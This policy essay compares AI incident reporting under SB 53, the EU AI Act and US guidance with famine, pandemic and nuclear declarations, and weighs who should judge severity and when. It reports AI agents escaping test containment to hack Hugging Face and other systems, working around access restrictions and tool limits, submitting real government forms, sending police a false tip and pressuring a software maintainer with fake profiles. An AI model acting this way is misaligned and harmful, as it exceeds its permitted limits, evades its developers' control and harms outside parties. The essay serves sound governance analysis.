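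The event must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the case for reporting is weakest on this requirement. Arnold and Llerena consider an incident with limited monetary harm and no injuries to be far from mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. Although the harm fell short of the scale in the law's definition of catastrophic risk, the event involved two of the three kinds of conduct that the definition lists: a cyberattack without human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control. Whether the event made harm on that scale materially more likely is a matter of judgement, and OpenAI had most of the evidence.

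Snow's reading is defensible, but others are possible. The case also came to the office outside the law's reporting channel, after OpenAI published the event and the legislature asked about it. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A lack of reports does not help answer that, because companies would file none if nothing had met the threshold or if they were ignoring the law. Fischer and Presta found that, as of 30 November 2026, no breakout had clearly met the threshold.

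### Whether EU law required a notice

OpenAI did notify the EU, as GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* records, even though the event fell below California's threshold. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), classifies the event as actual harm because a malfunction led directly to an attack that compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure.

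Lawyers and analysts disagree about whether OpenAI had to notify anyone. The disagreement concerns both the harm and the models.

Fischer and Presta say the hack arguably falls outside Article 3 because it did not cause death or injury, disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights or seriously harm property. The Commission's guidelines say that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but they are not binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

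The wording of the Act favours the narrower view. The closest entry is serious harm to property, and taking a limited set of datasets and some credentials may not amount to that. The result could have been different if the agents had taken customers' personal data, because that might have breached data protection law, and a breach of fundamental-rights obligations does not have to be serious to count. Even if the Act did not strictly oblige OpenAI to report, it had reason to, because it had signed the Code, which sets a deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches.

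The dispute over the models concerns an exemption for research. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, quotes the Act as exempting "research, testing and development" of AI that is not yet on the market. Article 3's definition of a general-purpose model similarly excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release. According to TNW, OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model that it had never released. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the event therefore probably falls outside the reporting rules. He calls the gap structural because developers run the most demanding tests of a model's abilities before it goes on the market.

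The most straightforward of the three main replies to this is that one of the models was a product, not a research prototype. European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol has been released and is available in Europe, and that OpenAI has a duty to report serious incidents involving it. But DW reported that GPT-5.6 had launched only that July, and the test ran between June and July, so the model may not have been on the market when the agents got out. It also seems to have played the smaller role, though the words "directly or indirectly" in the definition of a serious incident may be broad enough to cover a contribution.

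Another reply is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face's systems were real. Article 3 weakens this argument because it defines such testing as temporary testing outside a laboratory to gather reliable data and check that a system complies with the Act. OpenAI had not arranged a trial on Hugging Face's systems, which its agents reached by accident.

The Commission offered a third route when it told MLex that using a model internally "might constitute market placement", to be assessed case by case. If so, an unreleased model could come under the Act as soon as its developer used it. This is hard to reconcile with Article 3, which defines making a model available on the market as supplying it for distribution or use there in the course of a commercial activity. A company that privately tests a model's hacking ability is not obviously supplying the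 model to anyone.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that a case-by-case approach was "not enough for legal certainty". He said the Act would need an update if the exemption does cover models that break out of their test environments. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, argued against that reading, saying the Act cannot create "a regulatory black hole" for an experimental agent that begins operating in the real world.

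Uuk's argument is stronger as policy than as a reading of the text. The exemption gives companies room to experiment because experiments are supposed to stay contained, and that reason no longer applies once an agent has reached someone else's computers. But the provision contains no exception for escapes, and the definition of a general-purpose model depends on whether the model is on the market, not on where its agents have been. The best case for a legal duty to notify probably rests on GPT-5.6 Sol, though no court has decided the point. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, relays a report that the AI Office found the documents OpenAI had volunteered insufficient and requested more, but that request does not settle whether OpenAI was required to give the original notice.

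A company may have good reasons to report an event even when it is unsure that it must. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) discusses another case, in which OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki. Hennis writes that companies have strong commercial reasons to read the threshold narrowly, but the Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which makes it easier to file when in doubt. OpenAI had also just told the public that it needed to disclose more, so a narrow reading would have looked bad.

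When reporting is optional, the developer chooses which incidents to report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported on 18 September that OpenAI had filed no formal report about RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent security researchers said OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit security flaws. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the claim about exploiting flaws. Euractiv also wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident, but a Commission spokesperson had confirmed on 7 September that it had. Outsiders can therefore find it hard to tell even which incidents a company has reported.

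### Why AI has no death rate

Hunger eventually kills people whether it is caused by drought, siege or rising prices, so analysts can use death rates to compare famines with very different origins. AI harms have no such common outcome. A patient's death, a stolen dataset and an unlawful refusal of a loan differ in kind, and a company could cause thousands of unlawful refusals without raising any death rate. The laws therefore list different kinds of harm.

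SB 53 comes closest to a common scale because it treats 50 victims and $1 billion of damage as equally grave. That implies $20 million per victim, but the law does not add different harms together. An incident that seriously injures 40 people and causes $900 million of damage therefore falls below both limits, at 80% of one and 90% of the other. The EU's definition has no figures that could be used to combine harms.

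A death rate also needs a population and a period, and AI laws specify neither. A famine survey adds up many separate deaths, but California's limit of 50 victims applies to a single incident. A model that contributed to one serious injury in each of 60 unconnected events would not reach it. The OECD's definitions allow small incidents to add up to a serious one. Tech Policy Press' *EU regulations are not ready for multiagent AI incidents* argues that the EU's draft guidance on high-risk systems concentrates on single systems and single failures. It warns that some of the most serious risks come from AI systems interacting, with effects that build up over many events.

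Regulators who wanted a rate would still have to decide whose harm to measure. A rate of injuries per user would leave out people who never used the system. Hugging Face, for example, took no part in OpenAI's test, so any count of the test's participants would exclude it.

An event is an AI incident only if an AI system contributed to it, and that can also be hard to establish. Article 73 lowers the standard of proof to a "reasonable likelihood", but someone still needs evidence of a link. Hugging Face knew what the intruder had reached and suspected that it came from a leading AI lab, but only OpenAI's own investigation confirmed the source. If OpenAI had not made the connection, or had not announced it, the hack might have remained unsolved. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed such escapes, and that their competitors' silence did not mean they had no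 escapes to report. The number of known AI incidents therefore depends partly on how much companies look for and disclose.

Some AI thresholds concern the risk of future harm more than harm already done, and no survey can measure that risk directly. The Hugging Face intrusion did limited harm, but it alarmed people because of what it suggested the same models, or better ones, might do elsewhere. The IPC separates its warnings of famine risk from its famine classifications. SB 53, by contrast, lists risk and harm together, so a critical safety incident can be either an injury or a deception that shows catastrophe has become more likely.

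Judging whether a risk has materially increased requires an estimate of how high it was before. In California, that estimate would usually come from the developer. The law requires the largest developers to send summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models to the state, by default every three months. It does not require any outside body to make its own estimate, and it does not say how large an increase is material.

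Arnold and Llerena regard this as backwards. Incident reports are supposed to give the authorities the information they need to judge a danger, but California's rule on deception requires a report only if the danger has already been shown. The developer therefore has to decide how dangerous its model is before the state is entitled to the facts. MSF, by contrast, did not have to show that there was a famine in Zamzam before it measured children's arms there. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of unexpected behaviour and safety failures before any harm occurs, and GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses.

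## Who has the authority to declare

British India gave its provincial governments the power to declare famine. After a famine in 1876–78 that killed several million people, the colonial government appointed a Famine Commission, which reported in 1880 and drafted a model code. From 1883 the provinces adopted Famine Codes based on it.

The codes told district officers to watch for signs such as rising food prices and people wandering in search of work. An officer who suspected famine could open "test works", where anyone could earn a bare subsistence wage for hard labour such as breaking stones. If large numbers came, they probably had no other way to eat. The officer reported the results to the provincial government, which decided whether to declare a famine. A declaration obliged the government to provide work for people who could labour and free relief for those who could not.

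A provincial government was well placed to judge whether there was a famine, because it had officers in every district. Provinces declared famines, including those of 1896–97 and 1899–1900. But the government that declared a famine also had to organise the relief and help pay for it.

In 1943 the government of Bengal did not use its power to declare a famine. Japan's occupation of Burma had cut off some of Bengal's rice supply, a cyclone had damaged the winter crop, and wartime prices had put food out of reach of the rural poor. An official inquiry later estimated about 1.5 million deaths, and many historians put the number at two to three million. Thomas Rutherford, who became acting governor that September, told the viceroy that he had not applied the Famine Code because Bengal lacked the food for the rations the code required. The economist Amartya Sen quotes this explanation in *Poverty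 and Famines* (1981).

Rutherford did not declare a famine because the province could not do what a declaration required. He did not say that the situation fell short of one. The central government in Delhi could put pressure on Bengal and send help, but the army began large-scale relief only after Archibald Wavell became viceroy in October. The codes set up no independent body to which a district officer could appeal.

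### Why governments lead the IPC's working groups

The IPC also gives governments a central role. It assumes that they want to get aid to their starving people, and it depends on their clinics, crop records and permission to travel. Haan told Reuters that government involvement can be the system's greatest strength because it helps countries solve their own problems. Masri and colleagues report that he also saw relying on governments to cooperate as a weakness.

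Governments have reasons not to cooperate. A famine finding embarrasses them abroad and can weaken their support at home, since feeding people is one of their most basic duties. Some of their objections are less self-serving. *How is a famine declared?* (Welsh, 2022) notes that officials in countries where famine was likely have argued that a blanket declaration would mislead donors and could hold back development investment elsewhere in the country.

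The conflict of interest is worst in a civil war, when the official who heads the working group may represent one of the armies. Jeremy Konyndyk, the president of Refugees International and a former head of the US government's disaster assistance office, told Reuters that the arrangement "inadvertently gives a veto to any belligerent party" opposed to a famine declaration.

A government that heads a working group of the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) can hold up the group's work, dispute its surveys or refuse to agree on a phase. Masri and colleagues found that authorities in Ethiopia, Sudan and Yemen had blocked or falsified data or tried to suppress the IPC's findings. But governments have no formal veto. Partner organisations can still request a famine review, and in 2021 the IPC published an analysis of Tigray that the Ethiopian government had not endorsed.

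Under a rule the IPC announced on 22 November 2024, its own experts must take over the analysis within two weeks if evidence points to famine and circumstances are exceptional, for example because the government is interfering or causing delay.

The rule addresses much of Konyndyk's objection, because a government can no longer stop an analysis by refusing to finish it. But the two-week period starts only when there is evidence of famine, and a government can prevent anyone from collecting that evidence by keeping survey teams out. IPC experts who take over also start with whatever data the working group had, and they cannot order an army to open a road.

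After a takeover, the IPC may also lose the cooperation that Haan valued. A government that has lost control of an analysis has less reason to admit the next survey team. The rule therefore makes most sense as a last resort, when the government is already withholding help.

### Funders, panels and outsiders

One advantage of letting a funder declare a famine is that it could also pay for the response. But a funder mostly knows what others report to it, and a finding of famine puts it under pressure to spend more. It may also have allies to protect. Western governments pay for the IPC, and the United States pays for FEWS NET. According to Santana, the US pushed in December 2024 for a famine warning for northern Gaza to be retracted.

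The Famine Review Committee has less to lose from either answer, because its members do not have to feed anyone or defend a military campaign. But Santana's lists of members show that it draws on a small group of people. Haan, who devised the IPC, and the food security specialist Daniel Maxwell took part in all four listed reviews: South Sudan in 2017, Tigray in 2021, Sudan in 2024 and Gaza in 2025. An IPC manager chaired or co-chaired each one. A scientist from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a government agency, sat on the first three.

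The committee is therefore more independent of the governments it reviews than of the IPC. Keeping the same members helps it treat similar cases alike, but any blind spot they share will carry over from one case to the next. Santana objects that none of them live under famine conditions. Adding someone who does would bring knowledge that surveys miss, though that person might face pressure or danger at home.

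An outsider with evidence can publish it without anyone's permission. MSF published its findings on Zamzam in February 2024, six months before the IPC announced a famine there. The head of North Darfur's health ministry replied that MSF had exaggerated to raise money. MSF defended its statistics but had no authority to settle the dispute, and a charity that treats hungry children will always be open to that accusation. Outsiders also tend to know one place well and the surrounding region much less.

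| Who decides | What it knows | What it stands to lose | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party responsible for the harm | Usually the most, including the cause | Money, reputation and freedom to carry on; possibly a court case | A regulator or court, if it learns of the case |
| Affected government | What its own officials report; it also controls what others can find out | Standing at home and abroad; in a war, perhaps a military advantage | IPC experts can take over its analysis, but cannot make it admit survey teams |
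| Funder | What others report to it | The money it would have to give, and good relations with allies | Nobody directly, though other funders can pay instead |
| Independent panel | Only the evidence that others collected | Its reputation for being right | For famine, no higher panel, though the working group may adjust its own final analysis |
| Outsider with evidence | One place or event in detail | Access, its credibility and sometimes the safety of its staff | Nobody can stop it publishing, but anyone can ignore it |

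The same organisation can appear in more than one row. For example, a government besieging its own people is both the affected government and the party responsible, so it has the best information and the strongest motive to hide it.

### Health emergencies and nuclear accidents

The director-general of the World Health Organization has the authority to declare an outbreak a "public health emergency of international concern". This authority comes from the International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds almost every country. Before deciding, the director-general consults the country where the outbreak began and hears from an emergency committee of outside experts. If the country disagrees, it and the director-general have 48 hours to reach a consensus. If they can't, the director-general seeks the committee's advice and then makes the final decision.

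The committee's advice does not bind the director-general either. In July 2022 its members could not agree on whether to call the spread of mpox, a viral disease, to countries where it had rarely appeared before an emergency. Nine were opposed and six in favour. The director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared one anyway on 23 July, when countries had reported more than 16,000 cases. No director-general had previously declared an emergency without the committee's backing. In January 2020, when the committee was divided over the new coronavirus in China, Tedros had waited a week for it to agree.

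This arrangement separates the experts' opinion from the decision and makes clear who is answerable for the result. It also leaves a great deal to the judgment of one person, whom the member states elect and whose organisation they fund. The system for declaring famine has an expert committee but no equivalent of the director-general.

The rating of nuclear accidents is closer to self-judgment, because each country rates events on its own territory. Countries use the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which runs from 1, an anomaly, to 7, a major accident. The International Atomic Energy Agency maintains the scale and circulates the ratings, but it cannot impose a different rating.

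Japan's nuclear regulator first gave the March 2011 Fukushima accident a provisional rating of 4. On 15 March the head of France's nuclear safety authority said it had reached level 6. Japan raised its rating to 5 on 18 March and to 7 only on 12 April, when it had estimates of how much radioactive material had escaped. The regulator belonged to the same ministry that promoted nuclear power, so it had reason to prefer a low rating, although early estimates after a meltdown would be uncertain in any country.

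The low rating did less damage than it might have because the evacuation did not depend on it. The government had ordered people within 20 kilometres to leave on 12 March, the day of the first provisional rating. Foreign experts could also estimate the release from radiation readings and challenge Japan's figure in public. In Japan, a public authority had the final say on the rating, not the company that ran the plant.

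### Companies' rulings on their own capability thresholds

Several AI developers have set their own capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise stricter safeguards, and they decide for themselves when a model has reached one. Anthropic (2025) published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4. The company had determined that Opus 4 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, so its safety policy did not depend on the report's conclusions. It still asked an internal team and METR, a nonprofit evaluator, to review the report, and it published their reviews with some text removed.

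A company can also change the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. It also contains Claude's review of one of its risk assessments. Revising a threshold makes sense when researchers understand a danger better, but anyone comparing two of a company's rulings has to check whether the threshold changed between them.

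Companies sometimes report findings against their own interests. In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It also disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons had not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms and generated some 133 million exchanges. A company intent only on protecting itself would probably not have published this. But the gap had lasted 11 months, and an outsider would have had little chance of finding it.

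### Anthropic's disclosure of October 2026

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic described a set of actions that its models had taken during tests and internal use without anyone intending them to. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts these into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
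- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to get round the limits of a tool for fetching web pages.

Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the hacking incidents it had reported in July and September. It withheld the names of the organisations involved at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

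More details came from the agencies affected. A State Department official told Axios that an Anthropic test model had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real one (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). In July, another model sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October.

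Accounts differed widely on how serious this was. The State Department official said the department had not processed any of the applications and that nobody had compromised its systems. The leaders of the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, called the incidents "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". Police in Philadelphia criticised the roughly two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip.

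"Minimal" may fairly describe 20 incomplete visa forms that nobody processed. It is harder to say whether the word fits a false lead in a murder case, because that depends on how the police used the tip and how long they spent on it. The police would know this better than Anthropic. Each party published its own description, and no public body had the job of choosing between them.

### The case for letting developers judge, and the reply

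A developer has advantages in judging its own incidents. It knows what it asked the model to do, which an investigator needs to know before calling an action unintended. Its staff understand the system and can start searching the logs without first negotiating for access.

The searches behind the September report required access that no outside body could have had without Anthropic's help. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of these, just under 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. The company reported no further cases as severe as those it already knew of.

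The same report contains some of the best evidence against relying on the developer alone. The first search missed a set of transcripts that turned out to involve internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August while preparing files to share with METR, and found a fourth break-in, from January, among them. The prospect of outside review had led the company to evidence its own investigation overlooked. The wider search also relied on Claude to review the conduct of Claude models. That may be the only practical way to read 9.2 million transcripts, but the reviewing model could miss problems if it shares a blind spot with the models under review.

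The claim that developers are faster holds better for starting an investigation than for telling anyone about it. OpenAI waited a month to inform Australia's government that one of its agents had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta. It later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before completing its internal investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

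A company also has much to lose from reporting candidly. Hoefer points out that a full incident report may show what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which could help a plaintiff or a prosecutor. A company can limit that legal risk by writing less, rating an event as minor or not looking very hard for problems. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, note that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed.

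Organisations outside the AI developer can sometimes disclose dangerous incidents themselves. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, revealed that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organisations during a hacking test. According to a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, one agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used fake online profiles to pressure the person overseeing it. The institute had this evidence because it ran the test, so it was also reporting its own failure. That makes the disclosure more credible, but it also makes the institute less of an outsider.

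People without such access depend on the answers they get. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar again asked Anthropic whether anyone there or at Irregular, the other firm named in the letter, had noticed anomalous activity in the test environments before 23 July. It said the company's first reply had not addressed this question. It also asked again whether anyone had collected network logs and who was responsible for reviewing them. Companies do not have to reply to letters from Congress, although such letters can embarrass them.

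The developer of an open model cannot judge whether a harm threshold has been crossed when people download the model and run it on their own computers, because the developer sees no logs. Matias and Zhang cite a University of Toronto experiment in which open models powered a worm, a program that spreads from one device to another. This worm also adapted its strategy as it spread. If someone released a worm like that, its victims would probably be the first to know.

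The developer's expertise, access and speed are reasons for it to investigate first and report what it finds, but much weaker reasons for it to make the final decision on how serious the event was. That judgement also depends on what happened to other people, and the developer gains most from a low rating. Nuclear regulators already take a similar approach, relying on the plant's operator for information without letting it decide the rating.

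### Reports to federal officials

The leaders of the White House task force responded to Anthropic's disclosure by saying that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm, in a process that was "not optional". Their statement did not define an incident, and Curi and colleagues note that it did not make clear how the government would enforce the requirement or penalise a company that stayed silent.

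The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle advanced AI. It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on subjects including "model control and accountability", according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Pentagon, will build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

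The next day, three federal agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The guidance defines near misses separately and lists notifying the government as one of its ten practices.

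This is a much lower threshold than California's, because it concerns what the model did and requires no deaths or damage. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look a lot like a control incident. But the practices are voluntary, and the word "significant" leaves room for argument. Under the guidance, organisations should establish their own criteria and severity scores. It lists incident severity scores as an area for future work, so two companies could follow it faithfully and give the same event different ratings.

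Federal officials would have less reason than a developer to play down an incident, but they have interests of their own. The Pentagon buys AI from some of the companies that would be reporting to it. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the Commerce Department, helped write the guidance. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. A certifier that answers to the president's staff could find it hard to rule against a company the president favours, or for one he dislikes.

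The government has already shown that it can overrule a developer without an incident threshold. Sy and Hudgins' *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to disable a powerful new model, citing security concerns. The administration used export controls, which the White House had first threatened after learning that an entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source familiar with the administration's thinking also complained of ideological differences and said the two sides spoke "different languages". The security concern may have been sound, but without an agreed threshold or a published finding, outsiders could not easily tell how much it influenced the decision.

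Federal officials have also not settled which company should report an incident when several share responsibility. NIST's bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (November 2026) lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work. Until those responsibilities are clear, the developer and the hospital in the earlier example could each reasonably expect the other to report the patients' deaths.

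## Declaring too late and declaring too soon

An authority that can declare a famine also has to decide how much evidence to wait for. The United Nations declared a famine in Somalia in 2011 after 11 months of warnings. By then, nearly half of the people who would die in the crisis were probably already dead.

### Somalia in 2011

The rains failed across southern Somalia in late 2010 and were poor again the next spring. Al-Shabaab, an armed group the United States had labelled terrorist, controlled much of the area. Bailey's *Managing Famine Risk*, written for the policy institute Chatham House, reports that donors had halved their aid over the previous three years and that their rules put relief workers at risk of prosecution if supplies reached the group.

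FEWS NET and the Food Security and Nutrition Analysis Unit (FSNAU), FAO's team for Somalia, saw the crisis coming. Nur, Busili and colleagues, in *2011 famine in South Somalia*, give the dates of their alerts, which include these:

- **August 2010:** FSNAU warned that poor rains could reverse the gains from a good season.
- **2 November:** FEWS NET advised that early support for people's livelihoods could reduce the damage.
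- **26 January 2011:** FSNAU reported crop failure and a severe water crisis.
- **21 March:** both organisations warned that extreme food insecurity was likely.
- **20 June:** FSNAU reported record food prices after a second poor rainy season.

*A Dangerous Delay* (Hillier and Dempsey, 2012) recounts that an alert on 15 March had already predicted "localized famine conditions" in the south if the worst case came true. *Another Somalian Famine* (Global Issues, 2017) counts 16 early warnings in all. Yet the UN's appeal for Somalia raised less in the first half of 2011 than in any of the three previous years.

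In July, FSNAU carried out 18 surveys in the south. Among farmers along the river in Lower Shabelle, about six people per 10,000 were dying each day, three times the famine level. The UN declared famine in two areas on 20 July, in three more on 3 August and in the Bay region on 5 September. It declared the famine over on 3 February 2012.

Donors committed or paid $94 million in the four months before the declaration and just over $1 billion in the four months after it, according to the Feinstein International Center's *Do Famine Declarations Really Lead to Increased Funding?* (2023). The declaration was not the only cause of the increase, because negotiators found a way around the counter-terrorism restrictions on aid at about the same time.

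### How many people died, and when

Somalia had no working register of deaths and had not held a census since 1975, so Checchi and Robinson (2013), in *Mortality among populations of southern and central Somalia, 2010-2012*, had to estimate the toll afterwards. They divided the population into 42 groups by region and way of life and estimated a death rate for each group in each month. They used a household survey if one covered that group and month. Otherwise they used a statistical model, built from 205 surveys, that predicted deaths based on armed conflict, epidemics, food aid and the amount of cereal a day's wage could buy. They then subtracted the deaths they would have expected without the emergency.

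Checchi and Robinson estimated 258,000 extra deaths between October 2010 and April 2012, including 133,000 children under five. They gave a range of 244,000 to 273,000 but warned that it was probably too narrow. The larger uncertainty is how many people would have died anyway. Two other estimates of that number, in which they had less confidence, reduced the total to 164,000 and 196,000. Only about 40% of the 258,000 deaths came from groups and months that a survey had covered.

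Masri and colleagues report that almost half of the deaths came before the declaration, and Global Issues puts the number at about 120,000. This share is less certain than the total, because surveys covered little of the period before May 2011 and the estimate of early deaths depends mostly on the model. An earlier famine finding would not have saved all 120,000 people, and it would not have been possible everywhere, because the count includes places that never met the famine criteria. Even so, a great many people had died before most of the money arrived. The UN's humanitarian coordinator for Somalia accepted that "we could have done more before famine was declared", according to UN News' *Somalia famine killed nearly 260,000 people, half of them children* (2013).

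### Four delays

Delays can occur between the harm and its detection, between detection and a finding, between the finding and its publication, and between publication and the response.

In Somalia, extra deaths began around October 2010, but the surveys that revealed the full death rates took place about nine months later, the following July. FSNAU normally surveyed households twice a year, after the harvests. Checchi and Robinson suggest holding the first round in February to April instead, and adding surveys whenever conditions seem to be getting worse.

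The first finding then took less than three weeks, but in some areas the three-part famine test itself caused a delay. When FSNAU and FEWS NET (2011) classified three more areas as in famine that August, they noted that food access there had passed the famine threshold "earlier this year". In Bay, the death rate among herders and farmers was 1.1 per 10,000 a day in the July survey and 2.17 in the August survey, and the region qualified only after the second. Zamzam's finding, by comparison, came six months after MSF published its survey.

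The result seems to have been published almost immediately in Somalia, perhaps because the country had no central government strong enough to delay it.

Money followed quickly, but aid took longer to reach people. The number of outpatient programmes for severely malnourished children rose from 388 in early 2011 to only 443 in August. Excess deaths were still above 20,000 a month in October.

Donors could have known that a famine was likely without faster surveys, though these would have helped. FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012) points out that its analysts had given a specific famine warning in March. Bailey calls delay "a politically rational strategy" for many governments. A donor that acts early may be criticized for wasting money or letting it reach an enemy, and if it waits, another donor may pay instead. Hillier and Dempsey add that the people at risk of hunger bear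 the consequences of waiting.

### The dispute over faster declarations

In February 2023 Somalia was close to famine again, and Devex asked several people in the field whether slow declarations were costing lives.

Arif Husain of the World Food Programme wanted a new method and new criteria that analysts could apply "within hours and not weeks". The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) was developed when most famines came from slow emergencies such as drought, which left time for large surveys. In a war zone, aid workers may have access to an area for only a few hours.

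Luca Russo, FAO's lead analyst on food crises and chair of the IPC's steering committee, was more worried about false alarms. If the IPC declared a famine where there was none, he said, "people will not listen next time". Still, he would have dropped the "famine likely" label and had the IPC declare a famine while admitting that some data were missing.

Vanessa Roy of FEWS NET said that countries can spend months or years in Phases 3 and 4 without enough help because everyone is watching for Phase 5, and that the word "famine" draws resources away from other places. Emily Farr of Oxfam said that donors, not the classification, needed to move earlier.

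Somalia's record mostly supports Roy and Farr. In January 2017 analysts projected a famine, and funding nearly tripled over the next four months without a declaration. *We Were Warned* describes this as a "No Regret" approach, in which donors relied on their field offices instead of waiting for a formal ruling. The country did not reach the famine thresholds. Funding tripled again after a risk-of-famine warning in April 2022. An estimated 43,000 people still died that year, according to the World Peace Foundation, so many people can die even when a country stays out of the top category.

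Husain's complaint fits other crises better than it fits Somalia in 2011, where a method that took hours would have saved less than three weeks. In a besieged city, donors may have neither a finding nor a credible warning, so telling them to act on warnings does not help. But a faster method would have to rely on weaker evidence, making false alarms more likely.

### How sure to be before declaring

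There is a standard way to weigh the two mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that a crisis has crossed the line, C<sub>F</sub> the cost of a false alarm and C<sub>M</sub> the cost of a miss. Declaring is a mistake only if the crisis has not crossed the line, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C<sub>F</sub>. Staying silent is a mistake only if it has, so its expected cost is *p* × C<sub>M</sub>. Declaring is the cheaper choice when

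*p* > C<sub>F</sub> / (C<sub>F</sub> + C<sub>M</sub>).

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the probability needed to declare a famine is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. An authority following this rule could therefore declare a famine even when it thought one probably was not happening.

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) reaches the same figure for Aesop's shepherd boy. When six villagers run to help him, they each lose an hour's work, worth $60 in total. If nobody comes, a wolf kills three sheep, worth $600 in total. Missing a real wolf therefore costs the village $540 more than answering the call, which is nine times the cost of a false alarm, so the boy should shout if he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%.

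Doctors have found that the rule also works backwards, from a threshold to the relative harm of the two errors. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* describes a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. By the same arithmetic, a committee that insisted on being 80% sure of a famine before declaring one would be treating a false alarm as four times as bad as a miss. That sounds indefensible unless a false alarm does some further damage, as Russo argues.

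Suppose a false declaration creates a one in three chance that donors ignore the next true one. Ignoring a true declaration does 9 units of harm, so the expected harm of a false alarm rises by 3 units, from 1 to 4. The probability needed to justify a declaration then rises to 4 / (4 + 9), or about 31%.

Roulston and Smith account for this effect when setting the bar for warnings. In their simplest model, the share of people who respond to warnings equals the bar for issuing them, so a boy who shouts when the chance of a wolf reaches 10% gets help only a tenth of the time. The best bar for his village is about 59%. After counting the cost of responding, that bar prevents about a third of the expected losses, compared with 8% for the 10% bar.

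Two of the Somali surveys from August 2011 show how much the choice of bar matters. If sampling error is the only source of doubt, the chance that the true death rate had reached the famine level was roughly 70% in Bay and roughly 30% among farmers and herders in the Juba regions, where the survey found 1.84 deaths per 10,000 people a day.

| Assumption | Bar | Bay (about 70%) | Juba (about 30%) |
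|---|---|---|---|
| A miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm | 10% | Over | Over |
| Donors may also ignore the next true declaration (one chance in three) | 31% | Over | Borderline |
| The response rate equals the bar, as in Roulston and Smith's simplest model | 59% | Over | Under |

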